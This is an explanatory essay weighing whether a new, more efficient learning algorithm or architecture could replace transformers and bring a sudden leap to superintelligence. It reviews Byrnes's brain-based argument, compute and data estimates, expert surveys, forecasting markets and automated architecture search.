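A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. Some researchers infer that there must be a much better way to build AI, since the brain is already an example of a better design. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the brain's algorithms at Astera, takes the idea further than most. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he argues that a small group with a few chips could go from an obscure research project to superintelligence in two years or less. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

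### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes starts by noting that, when he wrote, language models couldn't found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Groups of people manage this without help from a cleverer species, so some algorithm can do it. He believes language models never will, however much developers add to them.

Byrnes next argues that this algorithm must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the human genome and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which helped anyone survive on the savannah. Byrnes credits most of this to the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units, which starts out random and learns from experience. Neuroscientists have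 dozens of theories of how it works, but nobody has turned one into a program that does anything impressive. He concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet.

He guesses that the discovery would let one consumer graphics card train a human-level AI from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that went into the largest language models of 2022. Once the approach did anything impressive that language models couldn't, he thinks it would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, compared with millions in the forecast *AI 2027*. He says AGI will "probably" arrive in 5 to 25 years, but stresses that nobody knows.

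This prediction is about a learning algorithm, which is broader than an architecture. One commenter under the essay pointed out that xLSTM, Mamba and other alternatives all perform about as well as transformers, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that progress comes mainly from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck could be the approach they share. That is plausible, because hybrids and transformers both learn by using gradient descent to predict the next token. The modest gains from replacing attention are therefore only weak evidence against Byrnes's view, though they don't support it either.

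### What language models could do by late 2026

No AI is publicly known to have built a billion-dollar company by itself yet. The longest time horizon METR has measured is 27 hours, and building such a company takes years. A commenter objected that very few people could pass this test either. Byrnes replied that he had chosen a task far out of reach to show how much room for improvement remained beyond a perfect exam score.

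His expectations about research have held up much less well. He wrote that language models would remain useful tools, like search engines or programming software, and wouldn't become good enough to work as autonomous researchers. Yet OpenAI's model produced its mathematical results of October 2026 mostly from a single prompt per problem. He also argued that models that learn by imitating human text have a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, but a new proof goes beyond that knowledge.

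Byrnes could argue more narrowly that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its training text in mathematics, because a program can check each answer, but not in business strategy, because nobody can check a strategy quickly. That claim is still open. But the brain's existence shows only that some algorithm can run a company. It doesn't show that language models can't, and Byrnes says he doesn't argue in the essay that they can't.

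### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The parameters of Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, nearly 1,900 times as much.

A common objection to comparing children with language models is that evolution has already pre-trained the child. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that the genome is too small to hold a trained network's parameters, so evolution can't have done the equivalent of pre-training. (He gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, four times its actual size, so the correct figure strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, while the learning itself happens within a lifetime. He adds that even a fully trained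 model needs huge numbers of examples to learn each new skill, which a lack of evolutionary history can't explain.

The same arithmetic is much weaker evidence that the brain's algorithm is simple. A programmer can write out a transformer and its training procedure in a few hundred lines, so the genome's 750 megabytes could hold a far more complicated algorithm. One commenter suggested that the brain might combine some 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover, and noted that they would easily fit in the genome. Even a short description can take a very long search to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the brain's settings and goals.

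One brain also achieves less than Byrnes's list suggests. It took people roughly 300,000 years to build rockets, in growing populations that passed on what they learned. Byrnes does give a good example of what brains can do without that accumulated knowledge. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a grammatical language created a new one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. A language model trained on no language would never do this. But Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel reported in 2017 that small neural networks, trained to cooperate in a simulated world, invented signals and combined them to convey meaning. When a commenter raised the study, Byrnes replied that those networks weren't language models. Still, the result suggests that inventing a simple language depends at least partly on what a network is trained to do.

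### Words and other experience

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens by adulthood. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, use a lower figure of up to 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, roughly 75,000 and 180,000 times Patel's figure. Patel estimates that the largest training sets contain hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would be about a million times his figure.

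The brain receives far more data when the other senses are counted. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so one eye has delivered 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 3.5 times as much as Qwen3's training text, stored at two bytes per token. Much of this data is redundant, though, and most of it is evidently unnecessary for intelligence, since, as Patel points out, people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else.

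Another possible explanation is size. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. The scaling law that DeepMind fitted in its Chinchilla work shows how far this can go. It has the same form as Ai2's law for hybrids, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When a developer has divided the compute optimally between parameters $N$ and data $D$, the two terms satisfy $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large network has no parameter term, so it can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data $D'$, where

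$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. The saving would be larger for models trained on more text than is optimal, but it is unlikely to reach 100,000. If the formula holds far outside the range where DeepMind fitted it, people learn on a different curve from language models.

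A different curve may not require a different kind of network. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes that brains are extremely over-parameterised networks trained with very large, noisy adjustments. Such a network would perform poorly until late in training and memorise little, then settle on a solution that generalises well. If he is right, developers could get much of the brain's efficiency by training existing designs differently.

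Earlier experience also explains part of the gap on particular tasks. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simple video game in which players climb ladders and avoid monsters. People finished the normal version in under two minutes but took over 20 minutes when the familiar visual cues were disguised. Byrnes accepts that a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has years of other experience to draw on. He replies that nobody can yet give a general learning program 18 years of varied experience and then teach it to drive in 30 hours.

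Existing methods can close some of the gap by using more compute. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learns a model of a game, uses it to plan, and goes back over old moves to learn more from them. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was above the human benchmark, though it did very badly on several that require long exploration. If the brain learns from little data because it rehearses a great deal internally, an AI that copied it would need less data than a language model but not necessarily less compute.

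### Operations and energy

Joe Carlsmith reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One method starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving a signal every one to ten seconds. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what a single Nvidia H100 can do, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities.

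The table compares 18 years of a brain's life with large language models. The training energy is estimated for H100 chips that draw 700 watts each and run at 40% of their peak, excluding cooling and other equipment. The last row counts two operations per active parameter for each token.

| | Human brain | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to learn | 6 × 10²¹ to 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4), about 10²⁶ (recent runs) |
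| Energy to learn | 3.2 megawatt-hours | about 49,000 megawatt-hours for 10²⁶ operations |
| Operations per second in use | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | about 10¹³ (Kimi K3 at 50 tokens a second) |

The large difference in energy use is poor evidence about algorithms because it reflects the efficiency of nerve cells as hardware as well as that of the algorithm. It also largely disappears once the model is trained. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 43 seconds. Long reasoning tasks use far more, but the energy used in training is shared among everyone who uses the model.

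Counting operations is a better test of Byrnes's figures. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² operations. Spread over 18 years, that is 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. A top consumer graphics card, at about 2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, would need around three years at full speed to perform that many operations. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s in practice, which could finish in a little over three weeks.

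With Carlsmith's middle figure, the same education would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. A commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000 in mid-2025, which implies a cost of about $400,000. Byrnes's estimate could therefore be too low by a factor of nearly 30, and thousands of organisations could still afford the training. Training would be limited to wealthy organisations only towards the top of the range, where the cost approaches $40 million.

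Memory is a bigger obstacle to using a single card. At one byte per synapse, 100 trillion synapses need 100 terabytes, and a top consumer card has 32 gigabytes. Byrnes thinks much of the brain's biological detail does no useful computing, so a program might need far fewer numbers than the brain has synapses. To fit on the card, it would still have to use no more than about one byte for every 3,000 synapses.

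All these calculations assume an algorithm about as efficient as the brain's. They say nothing about how inefficient the first working version might be.

### From the first results to superintelligence

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this his main objection in two replies under the essay. He expects people to build weak, inefficient versions of a new paradigm first and to combine them with language models. He imagines an early version that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. At Carlsmith's middle figure, that is about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, several times as much as today's largest training runs, so only the richest laboratories could build it. He argues that someone with a much bigger cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

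The history of the transformer mostly fits Greenblatt's view. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM became enormous only with a lot of compute. Byrnes thinks language models are a poor guide here, because they depend on vast amounts of text and a brain-like system wouldn't.

He also draws the opposite lesson from the same research in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026). He estimates that post-transformer improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Chinchilla correction, have reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold since 2018. If researchers get close to the best version of an idea that quickly, a new paradigm shouldn't need decades of refinement either. He admits that one case is weak evidence. The estimate also measures compute saved rather than abilities gained, which grew enormously over the same years.

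Byrnes and Greenblatt also draw different lessons from the game of Go. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and then very little to surpass everyone, and Byrnes expects brain-like AI to do the same. Greenblatt estimates from the published training curves that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For a system that already filled the largest data centres, that would mean two and a half to four years of growth at 4.1-fold a year. If a system first became impressive on ten chips, its developers could add 3,000 more almost immediately. The central question is therefore how much compute the first impressive version needs, which neither of them can measure.

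Another commenter argued that natural selection builds organs through small changes that are each useful, so the brain's algorithm should have useful partial versions too. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine from cruder working machines, but someone who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes replied that partial versions may well work, but nobody will be impressed by them while language models do the same things better. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is less bold than it sounds because he starts counting only after the new system has overtaken language models at something important. Language models have improved so much since 2025 that a new system would now have to be considerably more advanced to reach that starting point.

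Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that a new paradigm or other algorithmic advance would deliver at least two years' worth of progress at once before AI could fully automate AI research. He gave about a 3% chance to something close to Byrnes's scenario, in which a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks. He counted the huge investment in AI as roughly two-to-one evidence for gradual progress, since people who expected a sudden leap hadn't predicted that investment.

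### Why nobody has found it yet

It seems odd that nobody has found such an algorithm if it exists and would be worth trillions of dollars. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. AI Impacts went looking for discontinuities and still found large, robust ones in only about a third of its cases. Byrnes's counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions, of which only the last is much like AI in scale.

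His best comparison was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It was still unsolved when he wrote, even though its solver would win a million dollars and lasting fame. He suggested that the proof might be hard to find without being long or complicated. In November 2026 mathematicians had a proof, found with AI.

The proof supports Byrnes's point. Generations of very able people failed to find it even though it was there to be found, so the failure to find a better learning algorithm is only modest evidence that none exists. But the proof can't raise the probability that this particular algorithm exists, so Byrnes still depends on the brain as evidence for that.

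It counts against him on the question of whether AI systems will discover the next paradigm. Some of his critics expect them to, as part of the gradual automation of AI research. Byrnes disagreed, predicting that language models would help only as other research tools do. That is difficult to maintain after the results of autumn 2026. If learning algorithms need as little compute as he thinks, an AI could also test thousands of them. The search would still be harder than in mathematics if incomplete versions look useless, because a program would have few signs that it was getting close.

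Byrnes maintained his main argument in later writing. In February 2026 he still expected a sudden leap after a change of paradigm, and in July he added a note to the original essay defending the same view. He wrote both before the autumn's mathematical results. He had also prepared a second answer to these critics, that it hardly matters who makes the discovery because the dangerous part comes afterwards.

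It does matter for the scenario he describes, in which superintelligence takes everyone by surprise in a world much like 2025. If an AI makes the discovery, it will probably be one of the strongest models, which the leading laboratories use internally before anyone else can. Those laboratories also have the chips to scale up a new algorithm at once. The leap could then be as fast as Byrnes fears, but it would start in one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

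## Expert opinion, wagers and estimates of timing

Byrnes is bolder than most researchers, but many share his doubt that current methods are enough. About three quarters of respondents to a 2025 survey thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and some people who developed those approaches have started companies to build something else. These opinions are fairly weak evidence about architecture, because experts have often misjudged which methods would work and how soon, and the best-known critics of the transformer will profit if they are right.

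### Surveys of researchers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that the central disagreement among forecasters is arguably over whether scaling is enough. The disagreement is about both whether more compute will keep bringing gains and whether those gains will add up to general intelligence.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of those who answered thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). Two thirds of the participants worked mainly at universities, and about a fifth were students. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so the 76% probably comes from a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

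Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this result as a judgment on large language models, but the question was broader. Someone who expected transformers to reach AGI after a change in training could also have answered "unlikely", so the result doesn't show that respondents thought a new architecture was needed.

Stuart Russell, who helped organise the report, blamed the architecture when he spoke to Live Science. He said current systems are all large feedforward circuits, in which data flows only from input to output, and that such circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly. As an example of the resulting gaps, he noted that ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. Russell's description fits a single pass through a transformer better than it fits a model that writes out a chain of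 thought.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% chance by the 50% implied by the median date gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Forecasters who gave late dates could think AGI needs an architecture that doesn't exist yet, but they could equally expect slow engineering or high costs.

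### How well experts have predicted AI

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose several. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reports that 47.9% chose cognitive science, 42.0% chose integrated cognitive architectures, the same share chose algorithms from neuroscience, and 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, which became the dominant approach within a few years. About a third chose a method that was still completely unknown, and they were partly right too, since nobody had yet invented the transformer.

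In August and September 2025, the institute's expert panel, LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Several panelists with low estimates wrote that such a result would take "entirely new architectures". Those with high estimates mostly expected improved language models, working with mathematicians and proof-checking software, to be enough.

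The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived just over a year later. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, so the median wasn't necessarily a bad forecast. Some panellists also gave low estimates only because the prize rules require at least two years of checking. But the argument that language models couldn't do this kind of mathematics turned out to be wrong, unless a laboratory secretly replaced the transformer.

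Other forecasts were also too cautious. In late 2025, the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five of 15 problems, according to a commenter, so luck may have played a part. By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that its participants' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue.

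### Five critics and their stakes

For years, Yann LeCun has objected to relying on language models. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," he said before he left Meta, as quoted in Transformer. He wants to pair a world model like V-JEPA 2 with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build this and raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

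Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks a new age of research is now beginning, "just with big computers". In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said current models generalise far worse than people and guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Investors had valued his company, Safe Superintelligence, at $32 billion earlier that year, before it had a product. He hasn't disclosed the company's method, so it may not involve a new architecture.

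At OpenAI, Jerry Tworek believed that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. According to *离开OpenAI和Google后* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin), he changed his mind after watching test scores rise faster than reliability in real use. He argues that developers design training tasks around the abilities they want, then test the model on similar tasks. When the model fails at something new, people at the laboratory collect examples and retrain it, but it learns nothing lasting from its own work.

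Tworek sees two existing ways around this but is satisfied with neither. A model can use new information in its prompt, but loses it when the conversation ends or the software shortens the text. Developers can also keep adjusting the parameters, but that takes a lot of data and can destroy older skills. He wants to build learning into the architecture. His co-founder at Core Automation, Rohan Anil, who helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini, regards chains of thought as a workaround that uses a lot of computation to make up for networks having too few layers. Neither founder insists on abandoning the transformer completely.

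Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, said in 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers, VentureBeat reported. He thought that competition and pressure for quick results had narrowed the field, so that researchers could miss the next big idea while refining the transformer. His objection was more to how research works than to any proven limit of the architecture. Jones co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that promotes alternative approaches.

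Łukasz Kaiser, another co-author, made the most direct claim for architecture when he endorsed Pathway's BDH-CQ. He had invested in Pathway in its 2024 funding round, which is a reason to discount his view of the result's importance. He also has an opposing interest, because he worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

A financial stake doesn't make someone wrong. Tworek and Sutskever gave up senior jobs at a successful laboratory, which suggests they believe what they say, and executives who promote scaling have even more money at risk. A bigger weakness in their case is that the five disagree about what is missing. LeCun says it is a model of the physical world, Sutskever better generalisation and Tworek learning after deployment, so their agreement that something is missing lends little support to any one design. John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, has been more modest, saying "It's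 hard to know what we need" in a remark quoted in *AGI, ASI, A\*I*.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the start-up MosaicML, made a bet with Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who wrote a well-known line-by-line guide to the transformer's code. Frankle bet on the transformer and Rush bet against it. The bet has a deadline and was public by October 2022, when Potts (2022) listed it in the notes to a podcast interview with Rush.

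Manifold's play-money prediction market *Is attention all you need?* tracks the bet and quotes its terms. Frankle wins if, on 1 January 2027, "a Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing". The quoted terms don't define "Transformer-like". One trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported that he said they count as long as each expert is a transformer. Another asked about Jamba, a 2024 hybrid of Mamba and attention, but only a fellow trader replied.

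The question about hybrids matters more in 2026 than it did then, since Kimi K3.1 Pro is transformer-like only if the term is defined loosely. It may not decide the bet, however, because closed models of undisclosed design have the top scores on most tests. Frankle will probably win by default, since Rush would need evidence that one of those models has abandoned the transformer design.

Forecasters have given quite different odds. In May 2024 a question by will_aldred and elifland opened on Metaculus, a forecasting site, asking whether transformers would still lead on most language benchmarks. At one point, 13 forecasters put the chance at 72%. By October 2025, 19 forecasters put it at 98%. On Manifold, the price was 56% at one stage and later 64%, with 129 traders. One trader sold a bet against the transformer because he expected researchers to spend the next few years on reinforcement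 learning instead of new architectures.

Doubt about the wording may explain some of the gap between 64% and 98%. Another Manifold question, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, counts "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" as a new architecture, provided that the model is also significantly better in some important way. Kimi K3 could therefore count as transformer-like in the bet but as a departure from the transformer in this market. The market stood at 39% for an advance by the end of 2026, but only six people had traded in it. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* gives transformers the win if the result is too close to call. None of these prices is a direct estimate of the chance that someone will find a much better design.

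### Scott Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander tries to estimate that chance from history in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, then estimates how long people would have to wait for something that could. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

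The rule follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the last advance came $T$ years ago and the whole gap is $L$ years long, the share of the gap that has passed, $T/L$, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within $t$ years if $L$ is at most $T+t$, so

$$P(\text{advance within } t \text{ years}) = P\!\left(\frac{T}{L} \ge \frac{T}{T+t}\right) = 1-\frac{T}{T+t} = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

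The transformer was nine years old in 2026, and setting $T$ to 9 gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within a little over five years.

The answer depends heavily on which event is chosen as the starting point. Alexander's own list of landmarks also includes chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024.

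| Last comparable advance | Years ago | Chance within 3 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 16 years |

The two most recent were changes in training, so the wait for a new architecture shouldn't be measured from them. Counting only replacements of language architectures gives a lower figure than any of these. The LSTM appeared in 1997, and the transformer replaced it 20 years later. If one replacement in the 29 years since 1997 is treated as a constant rate, the chance of another within three years is only about 10%.

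The assumption of a random moment also produces odd results. One day after the transformer paper came out, the formula would have given even odds of an equally important advance by the following day. Nobody could have applied it then, because the paper's importance only became clear later. Similarly, the transformer's successor may already have been published, though its importance isn't yet clear. In that case, the remaining wait is for a developer to train it at a large enough scale.

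Alexander considers the objections that easy discoveries come first, which should slow progress, and that the number of researchers keeps growing, which should speed it up. He thinks the two have roughly cancelled out in the past. If research effort doubles every three years, a figure chosen only for illustration, then one unit of work in the three years after the transformer was followed by two in the next three and four in the three after that, for a total of seven. The next three years will add eight. Measuring the gap in work instead of years gives a chance of 8/15, or 53%, for those three years. This supports his view that the simple formula is too slow, provided that ideas don't get harder to find.

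He also expects little delay between invention and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to scaling up, which laboratories have now done. However, DeltaNet's update rule also took five years to get from publication to Kimi K3, although much larger clusters were available throughout.

Even if the 25% is right, it applies to the next advance as important as the transformer, so the probability of reaching AGI by that route must be lower unless one such advance is certain to be enough. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes gradual evolution of today's methods from paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures, and concludes that predicting the shifts and their effects is "near impossible". Alexander's estimate is much too sensitive to its starting date to use as a forecast, and is most convincing as a reply to people who are confident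 that a new paradigm is decades away.

### Whether the old trend would resume

Alexander's second claim is that a new paradigm would start where language models stopped and then improve at the same rate. He expects laboratories to keep scaling until scaling stops working, spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and then carry on. The best forecast of AI progress would therefore be the current trend, whether or not transformers can continue it.

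The sequence he describes doesn't match recent events very well. Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia put recurrent layers into large models while scaling was still working, much as engineers gave up vacuum tubes before reaching their limits.

Alexander's claim about the starting point is better supported, at least as a minimum, because a laboratory has no reason to adopt a design that performs worse than its existing models. But the new design could start well above them. If a successor repeated the transformer's advantage, a laboratory with enough chips could gain several years' worth of ordinary growth in a single training run.

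Past paradigm shifts have affected the rate of improvement differently. The transistor left the trend in computing costs roughly unchanged, consistent with Alexander's claim, whereas the first electronic computers and the transformer each brought faster improvement. The current trend is a sensible default for the next few years, but these cases don't justify much confidence that a real paradigm shift would leave it unchanged.

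Forecasters who extrapolate a trend can also miss something new. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that continual learning requires an architecture designed for it, and that developers can't add it to an existing language model with reinforcement learning. If so, a successor to the transformer might get ordinary scores on today's tests but become much more useful after a month of office work.

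### Searching for architectures with AI

These estimates all assume that people will keep making the discoveries. The title of Dubach's essay, *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, suggests instead that architecture design will be automated. Byrnes doubted that language models would find the next paradigm, but researchers have spent about ten years automating parts of the search.

Early results from automated architecture search were disappointing. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used hundreds of graphics processors to train one network to design others. It produced a recurrent layer that reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard text collection, 3.6 lower than the previous record. A year later, Gábor Melis and colleagues got below 60 by carefully tuning the settings of an ordinary LSTM, which showed that people had underrated the older design.

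In a later and more successful search, *Primer* (2021), David So and colleagues at Google had a program mutate the code of a transformer and keep the versions that learned fastest. Most of the benefit came from two small changes: squaring the output of a simple function inside the network, and blending each query, key and value with those of the few tokens before it. At 500 million parameters, the result cut training compute fourfold compared with an older transformer design. At 1.9 billion, it matched an ordinary transformer's performance on a set of tasks with a third of the compute. The researchers reported that the advantage grew with scale. Gated DeltaNet and KDA use a similar blending step.

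Language models can now propose the changes themselves. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Yixiu Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that invented variations on DeltaNet, wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results. The agents ran 1,773 experiments in about 20,000 GPU hours and found 106 designs that beat the baseline. The best were only about one percentage point better on average than strong existing layers, a much smaller gain than the title suggests. The small size of the models tested doesn't fully explain this, because Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's advantage over the LSTM with only a few million parameters. A search that starts from DeltaNet may be unable to find an improvement that large.

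Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves programs rather than architectures. It made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. This saves a lot of money at Google's scale, but it isn't a step towards a new paradigm.

These systems used much weaker language models than those of late 2026. The autumn's mathematical results make it more plausible that an AI could suggest a design that isn't just a variation on an old one. However, checking a new architecture takes longer than checking a proof, because the architecture has to be trained at several sizes.

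Any leading laboratory could afford that testing. On H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed and $3 an hour, a run of 10²¹ FLOP costs about $2,100. A series of runs from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, which would be long enough to reveal a better scaling exponent, costs about $2,300. Testing a thousand candidates, with ten attempts at each size to find good settings, would cost about $23 million, or about a ninth of the cost of one run at 10²⁶ FLOP.

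A search of this kind finds only improvements that its score measures. Measuring loss takes little compute, so an automated search could plausibly find the next scale-dependent gain. Tworek's goal, a model that keeps learning from months of work without losing older skills, is harder to search for. The program would have to give each candidate a long series of tasks, because a brief test could easily reject the right design.
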